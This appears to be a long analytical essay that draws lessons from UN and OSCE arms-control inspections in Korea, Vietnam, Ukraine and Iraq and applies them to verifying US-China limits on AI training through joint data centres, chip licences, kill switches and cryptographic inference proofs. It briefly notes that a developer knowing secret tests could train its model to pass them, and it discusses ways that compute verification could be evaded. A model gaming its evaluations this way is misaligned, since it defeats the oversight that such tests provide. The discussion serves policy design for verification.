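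The monitors could not enter Crimea, and Russian-backed forces imposed most of the restrictions on their movement in eastern Ukraine, including along the border. A separate OSCE team watched the border from the Russian side, but Russia allowed it at only two crossing points and ended its work in September 2021.

Russian and Ukrainian officers also staffed a Joint Centre for Control and Coordination, set up in September 2014. It could arrange local truces so that engineers could repair power lines and water pipes, because each side's officers could telephone their own commanders. Russia insisted that it was a mediator and not a party to the war, so the centre could hardly investigate Russia's role. The Russian officers left in December 2017, complaining of Ukrainian obstruction, and local truces became harder to arrange.

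In the week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the OSCE monitoring mission in Ukraine recorded a sharp rise in shelling. On 31 March Russia refused to renew the mission's mandate, which ended it. A court in Russian-held Luhansk later sentenced two of the mission's Ukrainian employees to 13 years in prison for treason. Monitors who live among the people they report on may face reprisals once their protection lapses.

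### Bias, narrow mandates and the will to fight

These bodies differed in who could stop an investigation, a finding or the whole operation.

| Body | Starting an investigation | Making a finding | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1953 | Either side could ask, but both pairs had to cooperate | Both pairs had to agree | The UN Command suspended inspections in 1956 |
| Vietnam, 1954 | The commission or either side | Majority, or unanimity on the gravest matters | The 1973 agreement replaced it |
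| Soviet proposal, 1961 | Either side, within a quota | All three members had to agree | Never set up |
| Vietnam, 1973 | Any party could ask | All four members had to agree | North Vietnam won the war |
| Ukraine, 2014 | The monitors themselves | The monitors published without a vote | Russia refused to renew the mandate |

Neutral members would probably have done better than partisan ones at Uiju, because they would have sent a team sooner and signed a report on what it found. They would probably also have done better at investigating the French irregulars in northern Vietnam and Hanoi's troop movements in 1973. In all three cases, partisan members delayed or suppressed evidence that their commissions could have obtained.

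Neutral inspectors would have done no better at a Korean port with no traffic. Grafström thought effective control would need at least a hundred inspection points on each side instead of five. In Ukraine, impartial monitors saw a great deal, but they could not close the border or punish anyone. The European Union did tie some of its sanctions on Russia to compliance with the ceasefire agreements, but Russia was willing to bear them.

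Better rules would not have helped once a government had decided to fight. North Vietnam meant to unite the country, and Russia invaded Ukraine in full view of the monitors. The monitors' partisanship does little to explain why these agreements collapsed, but it does explain why outsiders often could not agree on who had broken them first.

The best defence of the mixed commissions is that the alternative was usually no monitors. In Korea, the communist side proposed the neutral nations as a substitute for inspection by the armistice commission's own officers. Published dissents also gave readers more information than a bland joint report would have, if they knew each member's leaning. It is harder to test whether the monitors' presence restrained violence, because nobody can count the attacks that did not happen. The evacuation at Phat Diem is good evidence that it did, but only for one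 place and one month. North Korean officers told a Swedish general in the 1950s that the commission was the only obstacle to a new war, but they had reasons to flatter it.

A joint US-Chinese body to monitor AI training would face the same choices. The Soviet idea of quotas would suit it, because each side could demand a fixed number of visits to data centres without a vote. Members could then publish separate findings, as Canada did in Vietnam, so that a veto could not keep the evidence from being published. Finding a chair would be harder than in 1954, because most countries with enough expertise buy their chips or AI models from one of these two countries.

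## United Nations inspectors in Iraq and the governments behind them

The commissions in Korea and Vietnam included each side's friends as members. In Iraq, the United Nations created a body that was supposed to be neutral but relied on governments for most of what it needed. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the inspectors were satisfied, so it had much to gain from a clean report. UNSCOM depended on the governments that had just fought Iraq and were therefore adverse monitors.

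### Borrowed staff and aircraft

The Council expected the work to take about a year and gave UNSCOM no regular budget. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors. UNSCOM's spokesman recalled in an oral history for the United Nations that France provided protective suits, Britain computers and Germany helicopters. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours. UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, says in *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Yale-UN Oral History, 2000) that he was on loan from the State Department.

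UNSCOM had good reasons to rely on governments. Very few people have ever put germs or nerve gas into weapons, and most of them worked for a handful of governments. In the early years many countries sent UNSCOM their best experts, and its first team reached Iraq within two months. From 1996 UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's supervised oil sales, which let it pay for aircraft it had previously borrowed, but it still relied on governments for staff and intelligence.

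### The missing growth medium

Until 1995 Iraq maintained that its military biology work had consisted of ten people who wrote ten research papers. UNSCOM was most suspicious of Al Hakam, a secretive plant that Iraq said it had built to make animal feed. According to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, an internal inspection report in 1994 concluded that Al Hakam could not make biological weapons, which infuriated some of UNSCOM's own experts.

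That autumn UNSCOM instead drew up a balance of the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Growth medium is the nutrient in which laboratories breed bacteria. In December UNSCOM asked several governments what they knew about sales to Iraq. JTA's *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession* (1998), citing the New York Times, reports that Israel supplied documents showing that Oxoid, a British company, had sold Iraq 10 tons of medium in the 1980s.

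Iraq had fired missiles at Israel in 1991, so few governments had a stronger interest than Israel's in a finding against Iraq. But inspectors did not have to trust Israel, because they could compare a sales record with the supplier's account and with the drums still in Iraq.

UNSCOM reported the results in April 1995 in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so it had bought almost two centuries' supply of a product guaranteed for four or five years. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals use packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening. The types Iraq bought were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin.

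Inspectors found 22 tonnes of the medium. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the war. By this account, Iraq had sent medium only to regions that had riots. Iraq had not tried to resupply the looted hospitals, although it had tonnes of medium in store. It produced documents to support its story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

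On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin for use in war but denied putting them into weapons. On 8 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then released a large store of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, as UNSCOM's chairman reported that October in *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*. UNSCOM had the Al Hakam plant destroyed. UNSCOM had exposed the production of the agents through its bookkeeping, with help from interested governments, but Iraq admitted to the filled weapons only after Kamel defected.

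Other tips were wrong. UNSCOM investigated numerous reports that Iraq had bought Scud missiles from countries other than its declared supplier and concluded that Iraq had not done so. By 1999, UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported, according to *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), the report of an expert panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim.

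### Two eavesdropping operations

The security forces that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs. Inspectors listening for hidden weapons would therefore also pick up communications about his security, an extreme case of the transparency-security trade-off. In 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, allowed inspectors to carry commercial radio scanners. A Washington Post article reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reports that Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. The results came too late to help inspectors catch anyone moving weapons, but they showed how Iraq hid things. Ekeus told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the work might also yield information about Saddam Hussein.

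In March 1998 the United States took over this operation, installing automatic equipment that sent the signals to its National Security Agency. Israel had returned complete transcripts, but the agency returned only parts, and only to Duelfer and to Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus. UNSCOM had approved the collection of the evidence but could no longer tell what was in it. American officials said they passed on everything relevant. UNSCOM staff were suspicious enough that the Americans arranged for them to visit the agency and look at the raw material.

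Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence was running another operation that Ekeus and Butler knew nothing about. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi factories and laboratories, and from March 1996 radio relay stations carried their pictures to Baghdad. The American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the stations to pick up ordinary Iraqi military communications. The intercepted communications were valuable to American military planners but useless to the inspectors. Gellman's sources in Washington said the CIA had told Duelfer about the operation. Duelfer did not return calls about the story.

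American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting arms control. They went ahead because they thought discovery was unlikely and wanted access to Iraqi communications without depending on a multinational body. They seem to have underestimated the risk of discovery. By May 1997 an Iranian agent in Baghdad had noticed coded transmissions and suspected an American listening post in the UN offices. Britain intercepted his message about this and asked the Americans to explain it.

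Gellman's account relies on unnamed officials and on documents he did not publish. Ekeus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. But American spokesmen who had flatly denied such spying in January and February declined to repeat their denials in March. Butler's spokesman said he knew nothing of the matter. Close associates told Gellman that Butler had said privately that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if the story was true.

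### The effect on Iraq and the Security Council

The press reports did not end the inspections. Iraq had already stopped cooperating with many of them in 1998, and UNSCOM left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying and had barred American inspectors for a time. It also believed that the inspectors would always ask for more and that sanctions would therefore never end. The reports made the spying accusation much harder to dismiss, though it was only one of Iraq's grievances.

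The reports also made it harder for the inspectors to return. Some claimed that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets for the December strikes. The Arms Control Association wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. According to Inter Press Service, the United States and Britain could no longer press for the old arrangement. Butler was absent when Amorim briefed the Council on his panel's report, which mainly concerned UNSCOM. Inter Press Service reported that most diplomats attributed Butler's absence to Russian anger at his criticism of Iraq before the bombing.

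The Council did not agree on a successor, UNMOVIC, until December 1999, and Iraq did not admit its inspectors until November 2002. In the nearly four years without inspectors, Iraq resumed work on banned missiles. UNMOVIC says Iraq had not done such work while the monitoring system was operating. The Council's divisions and Iraq's wish to escape sanctions might have caused much of this delay even without the spying.

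### A successor that only received intelligence

The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) took over UNSCOM's powers. Its first chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA. His organisational plan, published as the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000), changed whom the inspectors worked for, as the Amorim panel had recommended.

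| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments, which paid them | UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government |
| Free experts | The normal arrangement | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's approval |
| Intelligence | Exchanged with some governments | Received through one office, with nothing given in return |
| Satellite pictures | Almost all from governments | Bought commercially, with some from governments |
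| Equipment | Mostly lent | Mostly its own |

Under the one-way rule, UNMOVIC could not tell a government what its inspectors had found at a site. It could still ask the government to clarify a tip, or tell it what kind of information would be useful.

UNMOVIC's independence had drawbacks. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, so UNMOVIC had to train many newcomers. It acknowledged that governments might share less information if they got none in return. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American non-profit, argued that a strict rule against sharing findings with governments would make inspections less effective. When inspectors found a suspicious machine, they had routinely asked the country that sold it for more information, and that country could use their findings to prosecute illegal exporters.

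The rules also did not stop powerful Council members from claiming privileges. In December 2002 Iraq delivered a long declaration about its weapons. Dawn reported that Council members had agreed that the inspectors would first remove anything that might help others build nuclear weapons, but then let Washington have the document at once.

### The false alarm of 2002 and 2003

An American intelligence estimate in October 2002 concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented similar claims to the Security Council. The United States and Britain were preparing for war.

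UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, including 88 sites that inspectors had never visited. It followed up governments' tips about underground facilities and mobile laboratories. Blix told the Council in February that one tip had led to documents about enriching uranium with lasers, and others to sites with nothing forbidden. His inspectors did find a breach, a missile that flew further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and began supervising its destruction. In March the IAEA reported that documents supplied by the United States, which supposedly showed an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger, were not authentic.

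UNMOVIC did not clear Iraq. A working document reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists sorts the unresolved questions into 29 groups. Most remained open because Iraq lacked convincing evidence, and only a few because the evidence contradicted its account. Iraq had destroyed many weapons, along with the records, without inspectors present in 1991. Its failure to produce the missing proof was not an admission of guilt, because it no longer could.

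Governments that wanted war treated these gaps as evidence of stockpiles. UNSCOM had calculated that Iraq might have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it admitted. The US Senate's *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved* shows that the American estimate repeated this figure. But an estimate of the most Iraq could have made before 1991 is little evidence of what it still had in 2002.

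An example with invented numbers shows why the inspections changed few minds. Suppose that a search of this length had a 70 per cent chance of finding any hidden weapons. An observer who was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had them should still have been 73 per cent sure after the inspectors found none, because (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.73. An observer who began at 50 per cent should have dropped to 23 per cent. More time would have brought their estimates closer together, and UNMOVIC later wrote that a looser deadline would have allowed greater confidence in its results. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 without waiting.

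The CIA then sent the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. Its first leader, David Kay, was a former nuclear inspector who had loudly advocated the invasion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* recounts that the group found none. This was more convincing than a clean report from UNMOVIC would have been, because it came from the accuser. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) suspected that Baghdad meant to resume biological work one day, but it had no direct evidence that Iraq had grown anthrax in its home-made growth medium after 1991. According to Worsnip, UNMOVIC's final report concluded that much of what Iraq had said in later years seemed to have been accurate.

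Governments with a stake in the outcome were right about Iraq's biological weapons program in 1994 but wrong about its weapons in 2002. In 1994 Israel gave inspectors sales records that they could check for themselves with the supplier and against the drums of growth medium. Much of the 2002 case rested on informants whom inspectors could not question, and the specific claims that inspectors could check often turned out to be wrong.

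### Using a rival's evidence safely

Governments often hold back evidence of a breach because publishing it would expose a spy or a listening device. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international agency can solve this problem if it can analyse and act on secret information without spreading it. They gathered data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation, and found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained wider inspection rights in the 1990s, which may explain part of the fall.

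Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, likewise considers such sharing risky for both sides but critical to verification. Secrecy protects the source but also hides the evidence from everyone else. Outsiders then have to judge the agency's conclusions by its reputation, so it is more important that they can see whom its staff work for.

The Iraq inspections suggest how an agency can limit the risks. It can treat a tip as a reason to look somewhere and base its findings only on what it has confirmed itself. It should own its sensors, choose the technicians who install them and decode its own data, because UNSCOM lost control at each of these points. It should give its intelligence suppliers nothing in return except questions. In public, it can list what remains unexplained without calling it a breach, and leave the political judgement to governments. The Amorim panel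 similarly recommended limiting the inspectors' public comments to facts.

Under these rules, interested states still decide which breaches the agency hears about. Carnegie and Carson find that this gives well-informed states subtle influence. An agency that acted only on American tips might handle each one impartially and still spend all its time investigating America's rivals. An agency could reduce this bias by asking many governments for information, as UNSCOM did about growth medium, and by reserving some inspections for randomly chosen sites.

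An agency that monitored AI training would probably face the same imbalance, because few states could tell it much about a foreign data centre. Its best evidence from partisan governments might be sales records, since chips, like growth medium, have ordinary uses but become suspicious in quantities those uses cannot explain. A chip maker's invoices would be useful even if they came from a rival government, as long as inspectors could count the chips. The agency would need to be more careful about accepting power meters or network sensors from that government, since the monitored state would have good reason to ask whether they also contained spying equipment.

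## Data centres and chips that both sides can check

If Gellman's sources were right, UNSCOM lost control of its equipment once American technicians built its radio relays. Two recent proposals would have both sides examine the equipment before either relies on it. Harack and colleagues propose that rival states build a computing centre together and check each other's AI work inside it. The second proposal, Plan A, would also let each state switch off the other's chips.

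### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues start from an ideal in which a developer can prove that all its computing followed the rules without revealing anything else about it. They expect any real system to fall short of this. To come close, the parties would jointly build, maintain and secure a data centre for sensitive checks, where neither could read the other's data.

The method relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. Anyone who has the file can recalculate the string, but in practice nobody can work back from the string to the file, or find a different file that gives the same string. A developer that has handed over the string therefore cannot swap the file later. The check then takes five steps:

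1. Both sides inspect the hardware in the developer's own data centre and keep watching it, so that nobody can quietly rewire it.
2. As the chips work, equipment there turns the code, data and model weights into commitments, and the other side receives only these strings.
3. The developer sends the files themselves, encrypted, to the neutral centre.
4. Computers in the centre confirm that the files match the commitments, then run checks on them, such as adding up the operations in a training run.
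5. The results leave the centre, but the files do not.

There are two ways to carry out the second step. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading chips that keeps data hidden from the machine's owner while the chip works on it and gives outsiders evidence of which code ran. The other puts special hardware in the network to make commitments about all the traffic between chips. The first could start sooner because the chips already exist. The second uses mature technology, but nobody knows how much it would cost or how long it would take at scale. Harack and colleagues suggest running both, since a cheat would then have to defeat two unrelated systems.

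If the two sides secure a data centre jointly, they must also control access jointly. Neither could let the other's staff in alone, because a short time with a machine might be enough to tamper with it. The host government could still seize the building, so Harack and colleagues treat its location as a matter for negotiation and say it affects how each state judges the risk that the other will abandon the agreement. A third country without strong ties to either side would be a safer host, if the parties could find one.

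Inspecting the code is harder. The developer wants to read every program that will touch its files, to make sure none of them leaks anything, but the monitor wants to keep some of its tests secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. Harack and colleagues recommend open infrastructure with secret test content, and research on ways to show that a secret test does what its owner claims and nothing else. They accept that such evidence may never be perfect.

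The online essay *If you can't trust, then verify* suggests limiting what an auditor computer can send out. The computer may analyse a small sample of a data centre's traffic in any way, but it sends out only a signed message that an exchange was within the treaty and that the inputs reproduce the recorded output.

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but twenty answers are enough to pick out one number from a million. A monitor that wrote its own questions could therefore soon learn the size of a secret model. It could not steal the model this way, since a trillion weights of eight bits each would take eight trillion answers. The parties would need to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

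Some questions need human judgement, such as whether an experiment was really meant to make a model cheaper to run. Harack and colleagues leave open whether people should take part in every check or only when the automated system gives an ambiguous result. An assessor could read the records inside the neutral centre and, like the computer, send out only a yes or a no. But the assessor could remember the main features of a model's design after leaving. Nobody outside could repeat the assessor's reasoning either, so the assessor's ties would matter as much as any inspector's. With one assessor from each side, each would need the right to send a separate answer, or the centre could deadlock as the Korean commission did.

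### Direct and indirect verification

Verification is direct when a state checks its rival itself, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, and indirect when it relies on a check by someone else, such as an international agency or the rival's own regulator. Harack and colleagues discuss this choice when considering what kind of institution should oversee verification. Direct verification does not depend on an intermediary's good faith, but it usually reveals more to the inspecting state.

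The neutral centre would ease this problem, because the rival would get an answer without getting the files. However, this only works for states that have inspected the building and its machines. A third country would have to rely on the two parties' assurance that the centre was sound. If the two parties agreed to overlook each other's breaches, the centre would not reveal it.

### Who holds the licence keys

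The same equipment can enforce rules as well as check them. A chip could require a digitally signed licence, renewed every few weeks, to keep working or to take part in large training runs. Whoever held the signing key could stop the chip by declining to renew the licence.

| Who must sign | Who can stop the chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The government of the country where the chips are | That government | It can license its own breach |
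| Both governments, to renew a licence | Either one | Each can halt or threaten the other's lawful work |
| Both governments, to order a halt | Only both together | A violator can veto its own penalty |
| An international agency | The agency | Its staff, funders and host country may have ties |

Baker and colleagues are wary of verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This protects an innocent state from a hostile monitor, but if the suspect is one of those parties, it has a veto, as Khrushchev wanted for the Soviet Union. Plan A instead lets either state act alone.

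### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published its plan in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Tremlett's *AI 2040* (2026) lists the named authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. In their scenario, the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026), and AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They put the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

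Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to the plan, explains its logic in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries do not trust each other, so he says the deal must be "trustless", meaning that it works even if each side expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. His later post, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists the rules:

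- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers do the same, and need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres that house the chips register, accept inspections and must be very secure against cyberattack.
- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and must be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run.

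Existing chips would move to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could visit. The AI Futures Project estimates that customer records and the size of data centres would let the two governments trace 98.5 per cent of them. The untraced 1.5 per cent could carry out a run at California's threshold within weeks, but Alexander reports that the group calculated a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. A run at that threshold falls far short of the sudden leap to superhuman AI that the plan aims to prevent.

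Plan A reduces the transparency-security trade-off by leaving fewer secrets to protect. Customers' conversations would stay private, but frontier training centres would publish their model architectures and training methods, so inspectors could not steal them. However, people running a hidden project could also read the publications. One reader of the announcement proposed the reverse, placing American and Chinese officials inside each other's labs and strictly limiting publication. Another replied that both governments would then know any dangerous method and could each use it in secret.

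Plan A also deliberately makes each side's new computing vulnerable to the other. If the deal collapsed, each could disable the data centres the other had built under it, so neither would come out of the slowdown able to race faster than before. Kokotajlo suggests kill switches, or building American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this kind of exposure makes states refuse inspection. Under Plan A, both states would accept it in the hope that it will hold them to the deal.

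### The surveillance objection

Several critics said that tracking every AI chip would be an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in a similar way. Factories register and accept inspections, pharmacies must show that they are secure, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can read. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people never notice the system. He admits that doctors and patients put up with a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages.

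The rules would not apply to ordinary phones and laptops. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, and linking many weaker chips together is a poor substitute. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could organise in secret. If production of these devices were on course to roughly double, governments might have to cap it or redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander concedes that the plan would restrict freedom in one way, by banning the training of new models with openly published weights after 2030.

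His reply is persuasive about private citizens, who would have little contact with the system. The comparison with medicines is weaker for the halt, because no foreign government can close an American pharmacy. A government that can stop every large AI data centre at home could also use that power against its own companies and critics. Baker and colleagues list the centralisation of information and power among the dangers of verification. Alexander discloses that he had a part in the plan and has recommended grants to organisations building the verification technology, so he is not a neutral judge.

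### Proving which model answered

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, open-source software that can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic's security researchers built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It then attaches a proof to each answer, and anyone who has the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

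Proofs have an advantage over the neutral data centre, because a third country could check them on an ordinary computer without trusting the building or the chips. An outside evaluator could also confirm that the model it tested is the one the public uses, which it cannot tell from the model's answers alone. Anthropic also suggests that regulators could use the proofs to require companies to serve only approved models.

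The researchers tested FlashProve on a compressed version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second on a single H100. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

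Even so, producing a proof took between 70 and 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the baseline for this comparison was processing a prompt. Models read prompts much faster than they write answers, so the multiple would probably be lower for a typical conversation.

The requests in the test were also much shorter than most real conversations. The proof covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Ticong reports that none of 192 answers generated in the usual way matched this version's output all the way through. A provider would therefore have to change how it serves the model or accept a looser check that gives less assurance. Anthropic has not announced any use of FlashProve in its commercial services.

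Other researchers are working on these limits. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves exactly how a smaller model calculated its answer, but about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve has to renew its commitment after roughly 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is meant for live commercial services and removes this limit, but the provider has to store about 32 extra bytes per weight, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

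### What exists for training

A FlashProve proof shows which model gave an answer, but not how the developer made that model or whether other models exist. The proof would still be valid if the weights came from a training run ten times over the legal limit.

Extending the proofs to training would take a lot of chip time. Only about a third of the operations in pre-training run the model forwards, as it runs when answering a user. The rest work out how to adjust the weights. Proving just the forward part at FlashProve's speed would take very roughly 10 to 30 times as much chip time as the whole run, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Proving a random 1 per cent of the forward part would add 10 to 30 per cent to the run's chip time. At *AViD Workshop 2026*, groups from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed the narrower goal of proving only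 how much computing a training run used.

Compute accounting is still the best-developed method for verifying training. *A system overview* relies on devices that record network traffic and on analysis in rooms cut off from any network, and keeps cryptographic proofs in reserve in case they mature. But Baker and colleagues listed several missing pieces in 2025, including tests that would expose code and data written to fool a partial rerun, and small computing clusters that both sides can secure.

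Estimates of how long the remaining work will take vary with what each writer counts. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices separate from the AI chips in as little as several months of focused effort, but expect a full system for data centres to take a few years. Alexander expects the technology for Plan A in one to two years. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and says it would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, money is a smaller obstacle than the untested engineering. In 2026 *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* was still appealing for engineers, funders and people who know the Chinese AI industry.

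### Where trust remains

Plan A's "trustless" deal would still depend on the companies that make the chips. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of an advanced chip after it leaves the factory, because the techniques that might work would destroy the chip. Confidential computing relies on a secret key inside each chip. A manufacturer that kept copies of the keys, or whose government demanded them, could forge evidence of compliance. Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to favour some findings over others.

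Inspectors could buy chips at random and cut them open. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips had a hidden modification, examining 300 would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At $40,000 each, those 300 chips would cost $12 million. If every chip had the same flaw, inspectors would need the true design to detect it, and chip makers guard their designs closely. *A system overview* describes a system that avoids this problem by using fast, untrusted chips only for heavy work such as reruns. Simple devices, which each side can secure for itself, make the commitments and compare the results. Harack and colleagues add that rivals could make such devices together in older, less advanced factories.

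People also have to check the cryptography. FlashProve exists as a written description, a formal mathematical version and running software, and the researchers do not promise that all three agree, so someone has to compare them by hand. Anthropic has published the code, so anyone can do this instead of trusting a developer about a tool that may one day be used to check developers' own training runs.

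Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence services to find undeclared sites, so a government with an interest in the answer would still do much of the searching. The 98.5 per cent figure is their own estimate and depends on complete and honest sales records.

Someone has to interpret the readings. Suppose equipment at a site compares a million samples of work a month with reruns of the same work, and an honest site fails one comparison in 100,000 because of rounding differences or faulty parts. That gives about ten unexplained mismatches a month, which a rival may see as cheating even if the host sees them as noise. The parties could settle this in advance by agreeing to ignore any monthly total below 20. An honest site would reach 20 by chance in less than one month in 200, and a cheat could hide very little computing within that allowance. But a bad batch of chips or a software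 update might cause thousands of mismatches at once, and people would then have to decide what had happened.

The hardest decision is what the penalty should be. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan describes in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's computing but includes almost nothing on how they would settle a dispute first. In March 1990 a Soviet railcar stood in the American compound at Votkinsk for eight days while the two governments argued about an X-ray machine. Under Plan A, either government could respond to such a disagreement by shutting down the other's AI industry, and would expect the same in return.

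That threat may deter a dash for superhuman AI, but it is too large to deter small breaches. A government will tolerate a run 20 per cent over the limit if halting its rival's data centres means losing its own, and the rival knows this. Licences that each covered one building for a few weeks would allow a smaller penalty. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what evidence justifies the penalty and how long the accused has to answer.
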